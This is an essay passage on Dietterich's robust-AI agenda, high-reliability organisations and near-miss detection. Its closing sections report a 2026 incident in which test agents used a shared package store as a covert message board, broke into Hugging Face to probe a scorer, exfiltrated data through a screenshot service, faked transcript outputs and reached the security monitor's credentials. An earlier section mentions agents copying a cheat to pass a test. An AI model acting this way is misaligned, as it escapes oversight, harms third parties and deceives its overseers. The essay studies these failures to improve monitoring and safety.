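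In simulated scenes, people did better than every model not specially trained for the task. But their accuracy at picking the three closest objects fell from 87 percent in real scenes to 25 percent in simulated ones, where they tended to answer as if nothing had moved. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison between them is only a rough one.

On text, models have nearly caught up with people, even on questions designed to expose models' weaknesses. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday physical and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent, and Claude Fable scored 81.9. SimpleBench has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model.

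The kind of unreliability that Kelly and colleagues found is easier to reduce than missing knowledge. If a model usually gets a question right, asking it several times and taking the most common answer removes occasional slips. As with any ensemble, this does not remove shared errors, and the concentration in visual perception suggests that many errors do cluster on particular questions. Models that had never seen a rendition would still misread many sketches even if we combined their answers by vote.

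## Who took up the agenda?

The companies that trained foundation models carried out Dietterich's eighth idea on a very large scale, but they had their own reasons for wanting varied data and would almost certainly have collected it without his address. The other seven ideas already had their own research communities by 2016.

Dietterich called his list "an inventory of ideas within the AI community". People already working on an idea tend to continue, so their later work can look like a result of the list even if it isn't. A paper that cites the address as the reason for its question is better evidence of influence. A grant or collaboration that connects the people involved is also better evidence, though to a lesser degree, while a shared aim alone is weak evidence.

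Citation counts give a rough idea of how widely the agenda was taken up. Dietterich's profile on the website AcademicInfluence lists 110 citations for the address, though its newest works date from 2022 and the number has probably grown since. It also lists 1,821 for the benchmark of blurred and damaged photographs that Dietterich published with Dan Hendrycks after the address, and 6,684 for his 2000 article on ensembles. These comparisons are a little unfair, because researchers have to cite a benchmark they use but can take up a question from a talk without citing it. Even so, 110 is modest for a presidential address in a field growing this fast.

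### A laboratory in Nanjing

The clearest example of the address's influence is Zhang, Zhao and Zhou's *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020), which calls the handling of unknown unknowns "the fundamental question" of robust AI and cites the address for it. They worked at the National Key Laboratory for Novel Software Technology in Nanjing, China. Dietterich had given his talk there on 19 May 2016, according to the list of presentations in Kumar.

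Their problem differs from the leaf in the insect net because the unknown category is hidden inside the training data. Suppose community health centres want a program to diagnose patients who cough and are short of breath. Their records label these patients as having asthma or pneumonia, but some actually have lung cancer, which the centres miss because they can't afford the scanner that would reveal it. More records of the same kind would contain the same error.

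Zhang and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier that may refuse to answer when it is unsure, with a fixed cost for each refusal.
2. If it has to refuse too many patients to be accurate, suspect a missing category. Buy extra measurements for some patients, choosing from a list of candidate tests.
3. Keep the test that most reduces the total cost of errors and refusals, and retrain the classifier with it.
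4. Let the first classifier diagnose the patients it is confident about and pass the rest to the second. Patients whom the second also refuses may belong to the unknown category.

It is easy to waste the measurements in step 2 on useless tests. Splitting 2,400 measurements evenly among eight candidates gives each test 300. Using 800 measurements in each of three rounds, and dropping the worse half of the tests after each round, gives the winning test 100, 200 and 400 measurements. That is 700 in total, which leaves much more data for retraining.

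The method assumes that the first classifier's confident answers are correct, so it misses any cancer that looks exactly like typical asthma. Someone also has to include the scan in the list of candidates.

The address motivated this paper's question, but the paper's tools came from earlier research on classifiers that abstain and on dividing trials among competing options. The paper also mentions three related lines of research, on changing distributions, open categories and confident mistakes, citing works from 2010, 2013 and 2015. Dietterich had not described the case of a category hidden by missing measurements, so here his agenda helped to produce something that was not on his list.

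### Grants and co-authors

The work of Dietterich's own group is strong evidence that he pursued the agenda, but it gives little indication of whether he persuaded anyone else. The Future of Life Institute's grant came before the address, since Kumar lists activities under it from September 2015, five months before the talk in Phoenix. Dietterich was therefore presenting an already funded programme to a wider audience.

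The grant had two aims. For classifiers, the team planned to add anomaly scores to conformal prediction, so that its guarantees would account for categories missing from the training data. For agents, it planned algorithms that would rule out unsafe actions before maximizing reward, and would ask people for help.

The 2016 progress notes cover only the first aim. The team found that ordinary conformal prediction worked very well when every test item belonged to a familiar category. When some items came from unfamiliar categories, a random forest classifier's confidence that those items were familiar rose as its training data increased. The team took this as a strong reason to develop new algorithms, and in 2018 it presented its method for setting an alarm threshold with a guarantee.

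Dietterich next planned a system that would control a robot or a car. Before acting, it would use a learned model to look ahead, and if the predicted path led to a state that the detector rated as alien, it would take safety measures and ask a person for help. DARPA's programme on competence funded work in a similar direction as the group moved from recognizing unfamiliar objects to predicting how a whole run would go. On his home page, Dietterich also credits the National Science Foundation and a gift from the technology company Huawei with supporting his anomaly detection research. Huawei had hosted his talk in Shenzhen two days before he gave it in Nanjing.

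Dietterich probably also influenced later work through his co-author Hendrycks, although a shared interest may have brought the two together. *Publications by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists two 2019 papers they wrote together, the benchmark of damaged photographs and a method that trains anomaly detectors on examples of unusual data. Hendrycks went on to lead *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The first two areas cover much of the same ground as the address.

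### Agendas that share the aim

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, appeared in June 2016, four months after Dietterich's talk and sixteen months before the address was printed, so it could not have cited the printed version. Dietterich's address also covers one of the paper's five problems, distributional shift. The other four are harmful side effects, reward hacking, safe exploration, and the supervision of systems whose work is too expensive to check often.

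That month, a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild covered causal effects, attacks on classifiers, risk-sensitive objectives, and policies that provably meet a specification. According to Kumar, Dietterich thought a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". Most of the work people presented there must have been under way before February, so the workshop is better evidence that researchers were already working on these problems than that Dietterich prompted them to.

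DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, came closest to taking up Dietterich's concern with unknown unknowns. It funded systems meant to detect unexpected changes in a task's conditions and adapt to them. But the theme was already at least a decade old, since Horvitz had devoted his own presidential address to the open world in 2008.

By contrast, the need for safe operation in control and robotics prompted the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025). In February 2025 the programme's researchers met a wider group of AI safety researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to draw up a new agenda. They found safety less well defined for chatbots or treatment recommendations than for a robot, where it is usually clear what counts as an accident.

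Gary Marcus's essay *The Next Decade in AI: Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has a subtitle that sounds like a reply to Dietterich. Its steps are hybrid systems that combine learning with symbols, large stores of knowledge, reasoning, and models of the situation at hand. They overlap with Dietterich's ideas about causal models and expanded knowledge, but Marcus had been arguing for symbols and structured knowledge long before 2016.

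Agendas can also resemble each other because they share funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants, including Dietterich's, and later funded the study in which his ideas received their most official consideration.

### The National Academies report

The US National Academies, which advise the country on science and engineering, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* in 2025. Dietterich served on the committee that wrote it, and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired it. The committee considered physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, all of which were among Dietterich's examples in 2016, and left out chatbots.

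The National Academies committee put the best classifier on ImageNet at 97.0 percent correct, while a common requirement for a safety-critical system is no more than one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high for such a system. Six detectors that each fail 3 percent of the time would all fail together less than once in a billion cases if their failures were independent, but they rarely are. The committee concluded that engineers must build systems that are safer than their learned parts, and that this requires a new discipline drawing on both machine learning and safety engineering.

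Most of the eight ideas have a counterpart in the report:

| Dietterich's idea | Nearest counterpart in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Robust optimization | Keep risk below a tolerance for every likely mix of scenarios |
| Regularization | None |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | Demand lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm |
| Robust inference | Represent and calibrate uncertainty about complex predictions |
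| Detecting model failures | Give every learned component its own novelty detector |
| Causal models | Prevent or detect the learning of non-causal relationships |
| Portfolio methods | Add other sensors and safeguards, and combine or switch between models |
| Expanding the model | Collect data on each novelty, then retrain |

The committee treated risk as harm multiplied by probability, which changes what training prioritizes. In an invented example, a car spends 95 percent of its time on motorways, where it misses 1 object in 1,000, and 5 percent at pedestrian crossings, where it misses 1 in 100 and each miss does 100 times as much harm. Crossings account for about a third of the misses but 98 percent of the risk. Training that minimizes the average error would focus mostly on the motorways. Dietterich's preferred measure in 2016, the average of the worst runs, also emphasizes bad outcomes,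 but it doesn't require anyone to list the scenarios first.

At least five of the ten research gaps in the National Academies report have no counterpart in Dietterich's 2016 address. They are the needs for tools to specify what training data a component requires, explanations of its predictions, verification methods that work on large networks, ways to evaluate whole systems in use, and task-specific metrics. Dietterich mostly asked which algorithm to run, while the committee also asked how engineers would know that a component was ready.

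The report's committee defines competence modelling as detecting inputs outside the domain where a component can be trusted, which is close to anomaly detection. It classes a system's estimate of its chance of success on a given case as uncertainty quantification instead.

In its National Academies report, the committee acknowledged that unknown unknowns remain hard to handle. It noted that collecting examples of novelty is paradoxical, because engineers who have such examples will usually train on them, and then the examples are no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back to test a detector, but the result is valid only if future novelties resemble them, which nobody can check before the system is in use. The remedy is an "outer loop" in which people and software detect each novelty, collect data on it, and retrain the system. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*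 (Frueh, 2025), Dietterich adds that the system must be revalidated and that, as in the portfolio idea, it should switch to a more reliable backup when a mistake seems likely.

In the report, the committee defines robustness as good performance under slightly abnormal conditions, and resilience as performing or recovering under unexpected ones. It found that machine-learning researchers had begun to address robustness but had left resilience "largely unaddressed". Resilience in this sense is close to what Dietterich meant by robustness to unknown unknowns, so the finding can be read as a judgment on how the 2016 agenda was received.

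The summary and the chapters on engineering and research needs do not cite the address. Dietterich sat on the committee, which is a more direct link than a citation would be, but it also means that the report is not independent support for his ideas. The report does show that specialists in control, robotics and safety engineering were willing to sign a document that treats novelty as central.

### The kinds of robustness he left aside

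Later safety research gave the most attention to badly specified goals, which Dietterich had listed among five kinds of trouble in 2016 but set aside. Three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* are about goals. A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing no mess, or learn bad habits because people can check its work only occasionally. The subject became more pressing when developers began to train language models on rewards. Vaid's agents, which copied a teammate's cheat to pass a faulty test, understood the programming problem well enough, so a better model of the world would not have stopped them from cheating.

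Dietterich recognized the importance of goals. He told Kumar that the big risk in AI is that "we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing". He also said that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had only done what its programmers told it to.

Attacks also drew much research, mostly on inputs altered to fool a classifier. Progress has been slow even there. The National Academies committee reported that on a well-established benchmark, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 percent.

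The committee left out general cybersecurity and the role of the people who operate and develop these systems, saying that each deserved its own study. Dietterich had already begun writing about that human role in 2018.

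## Why did Dietterich turn to the organisations around AI systems?

Operator error was the first of the five kinds of trouble that Dietterich listed in 2016, but he set it aside to concentrate on algorithms. Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book about autonomous weapons, brought him back to it. In his 2019 AIhub essay *Robust human organizations*, he explained that the book had drawn his attention to the Vincennes, an American cruiser with an autonomous defence system called Aegis. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy then overhauled its training of Aegis crews, using practices from what researchers call high-reliability organisations.

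In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that every AI system is deployed by a human organisation, and that powerful technology magnifies that organisation's mistakes as well as the designers'. In high-risk uses, he argued, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation.

### Five habits, and a pessimist

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised what such organisations have in common as five habits:

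- Preoccupation with failure: staff assume that the system can fail in ways nobody has seen yet. They study every near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different training offer competing interpretations of an odd event.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always follows the state of the whole system and asks whether the known inputs explain its behaviour.
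- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practise combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- Deference to expertise: in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank, and anyone may halt operations.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) gives the example of refinery pumps that fail repeatedly. An ordinary crew might just replace each pump, but a crew with the first habit would ask whether something else in the plant is causing the failures.

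The sociologist Charles Perrow had been gloomier. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Complicated systems surprise their operators, who therefore need the freedom to act on what they see. But where trouble spreads quickly, the response has to be fixed centrally in advance, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the usual reply, that high-reliability organisations centralise their goals and culture while leaving decisions to people on the spot.

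The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so the studies can't show how many others had the same habits and still suffered disasters. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because an organisation that has avoided accidents so far could still have one.

Dietterich took the hopeful side, but said nobody should deploy an AI system if the organisation around it can't become highly reliable. His example was face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, which made up 91 percent of all alarms. In a control room, a person could check each match, but an officer with a body camera has no time to do that when facing somebody who may be armed.

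### The grades

In 2019 Dietterich turned the habits into four tasks and assessed AI on each, first working alone and then in a team with people.

| Task | AI alone | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the situation | A | C |
| Detect anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Explain them | D | D |
| Improvise a remedy | F | D |

Dietterich gave awareness an A because the probability methods from the period of the known unknowns were mature. A system that uses these methods also predicts what it will observe next, so it can treat a very improbable observation as an anomaly. He gave anomaly detection a lower grade because it was harder with images and with systems that change over time.

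AI systems were much weaker at explanation. A bank's software can flag a payment because it is far larger than the customer's usual ones. The useful explanation might be that the customer has just bought a house and needs furniture, but the software may have no model of house-buying. Improvisation is hardest because planning software relies on a model, and people have to improvise when that model is wrong.

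Adding people raised the grade for improvisation but lowered the grade for awareness. Dietterich blamed the lower awareness grade on poor interfaces and poor communication. The grades are one expert's judgement, not measurements, and Dietterich repeated them unchanged in 2021.

### Crews who didn't know what the machine was doing

Several accidents led to the C for awareness. In one, a Patriot air-defence system misidentified a returning British fighter jet as an incoming missile. By Dietterich's account, the crew was new, the equipment was unfamiliar and the radio link to other teams was broken. The crew trusted the system and fired, killing two people.

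His other main case was Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009. The autopilot had been compensating for ice on the aircraft without the pilots realising it. When it could no longer cope, it handed control back to pilots who didn't know what was wrong. Federal investigators put more weight on the captain's wrong response to a stall warning and the crew's failure to watch their airspeed, so the crash is a weaker example than Dietterich made it. Automation that hides a problem in this way is still dangerous. A car that quietly steers against a slow puncture will feel normal to its driver until it can no longer compensate.

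People can also misread a machine that is working properly. Before the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, its crew thought one slider controlled both engines, but it controlled only one.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to track what each member of the team knows and tell members what they are missing. He also wanted the systems to monitor the team for overconfidence, complacency and "bullheadedness", and to halt operations or switch to a safe backup plan if teamwork broke down. He gave no method for measuring bullheadedness. A mistaken halt could be dangerous during an operation or an air attack, so the decision to halt would need the same scrutiny as any other automatic decision.

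### The pedestrian who jumped

These organisations value near misses because waiting for accidents gives them few chances to learn. Some near misses are easy to detect. For example, a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians can log every time it comes closer.

Dietterich described a harder case in 2024. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept the required 2 metres, so it registers no problem. For example, if she jumped back 2 metres and the car then passed 2.3 metres from her, the gap would have been only 30 centimetres without the jump.

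The recording contains only what happened, so the car needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Dietterich's definition in 2019 was roughly this:

1. Take the current state of the world and score how good it is.
2. Go back a few steps and change the state or an action slightly.
3. Work out the state that would have followed, and score that.
4. If the second score is far lower, the event was a near miss.

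Step 3 requires a causal model of both the pedestrian and the car, because the car might have braked in time if she hadn't moved. For step 2, somebody has to decide how large a change counts. If the change can be any size, nearly every drive past a pavement is a near miss, since any pedestrian could have stepped into the road. If only very small changes count, the system misses the jump. A simpler approach would treat the jump itself as an anomaly, because people rarely leap backwards near cars for no reason, but it would miss a cyclist who swerved gently.

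### Robust yet fragile

Dietterich also explained in the 2024 talk why carefully engineered systems remain vulnerable. Engineers list the known hazards, add a safety margin for each, and then optimize the design for cost, weight and so on within those margins. The resulting system is "robust yet fragile", a phrase from work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle. It withstands the listed hazards but may fail after a small change that isn't on the list, because optimization has removed slack that nobody knew was useful.

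The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this description well. Its designers allowed for the steady push of the wind and made the deck slender, which saved money. In 1940 a wind of about 40 miles per hour, much weaker than they had planned for, set the deck twisting until it broke.

This extends Dietterich's 2016 point that the best plan lies at the edge of what the model allows. The margins are one answer, but they only protect against hazards someone has listed. He also suggested being ready to redesign, by treating the original design process as one path through a space of possible designs and keeping it "on standby" so that engineers can take a different path when the world changes.

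Retraining a classifier on a new kind of object is an easy repair, but other repairs require changes to the system's design. If a car's software has no variable for the depth of water on a road, the car can't learn to avoid floods until somebody adds one, perhaps with a new sensor, and then retrains and retests the controller.

Staying on standby is expensive because a company has to keep the data, the simulators, the tests and the people who understand the original choices long after the product ships. Dietterich drew on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety, and that a safe system must withstand disturbances such as budget and staff cuts. The controllers that have to compensate include the driver, the team that updates the software, and the regulators. He noted that in 2024 people did all of this work.

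### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the facts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but some agents had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

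The agents could already produce the right answer to any task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway.

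METR had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from the company itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report, events unfolded as follows:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, and decided that the test could continue.
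- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, the security team found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or its significance.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity.

Three of the five habits apply directly to this list. Staff treated an anomaly as a nuisance when it was a symptom, nobody halted the test, and what one team knew did not reach the people who needed it. Perrow's side also has a point. OpenAI had introduced the package store partly to keep agents from contacting the public internet directly, and it became their main way out.

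The agents' conduct also makes the 2019 grade of F for improvisation out of date. OpenAI describes an agent that retrieved data by making a public screenshot service render a page containing it, then reading the text from the image. That was skilled improvisation, but the agents were improvising to get a high score, not to achieve anything OpenAI wanted.

In a discussion that AIhub (2026) published on 26 November, Dietterich said that OpenAI had monitored its agents poorly and was not properly structured as an organisation. He called fully autonomous agents a "pipe dream" and said that decades of safety-critical work had taught that "there is no such thing as automation", because people always have to build an organisation around the automated part to find its failure modes before they cause serious trouble. As examples, he cited software engineers, who now spend their time monitoring the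 AI that writes their code, and the robotaxi company Waymo, which had to hire human monitors.

METR wants companies to treat such events much as high-reliability organisations treat near misses. According to The Decoder, METR has urged them to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

### Can people watch that many agents?

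The obvious objection is that people are too slow and too few. At ten seconds each, reading 70,000 messages would take one person more than eight days nonstop, and the agents wrote them in about five days. False alarms add to the work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of 20,000 agents, and each flag takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 100 hours of staff time.

METR's own investigation shows the difficulty. Its team had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it handed much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". It relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands or outputs that the agents had faked, and METR could not rule out having missed others.

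But a shortage of human attention doesn't explain what happened in July. Staff had identified the message board two weeks before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. They needed the habit of stopping when something looked wrong, and one person with that habit could have acted. Dietterich also demands less than the objection assumes. He said in 2016 that nobody can check each automated trade, and he asks organisations to look for ways the system fails, which doesn't require reading every message. Where even that is impossible, his 2018 rule is that the organisation should run fewer agents or none. He regards monitoring as a burden that comes with using agents, and expects many consumers to refuse it.

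The objection is stronger when damage happens within minutes, because people can then only set limits in advance and let software enforce them, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading automatically after a steep fall. OpenAI is moving in this direction. Its monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions, are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and page them at any hour about the most severe cases. If the people on call can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

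The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is limited evidence because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and they may do worse on a different kind of attack.

A monitor that works at the agents' speed also has to be out of their reach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents that broke into OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.
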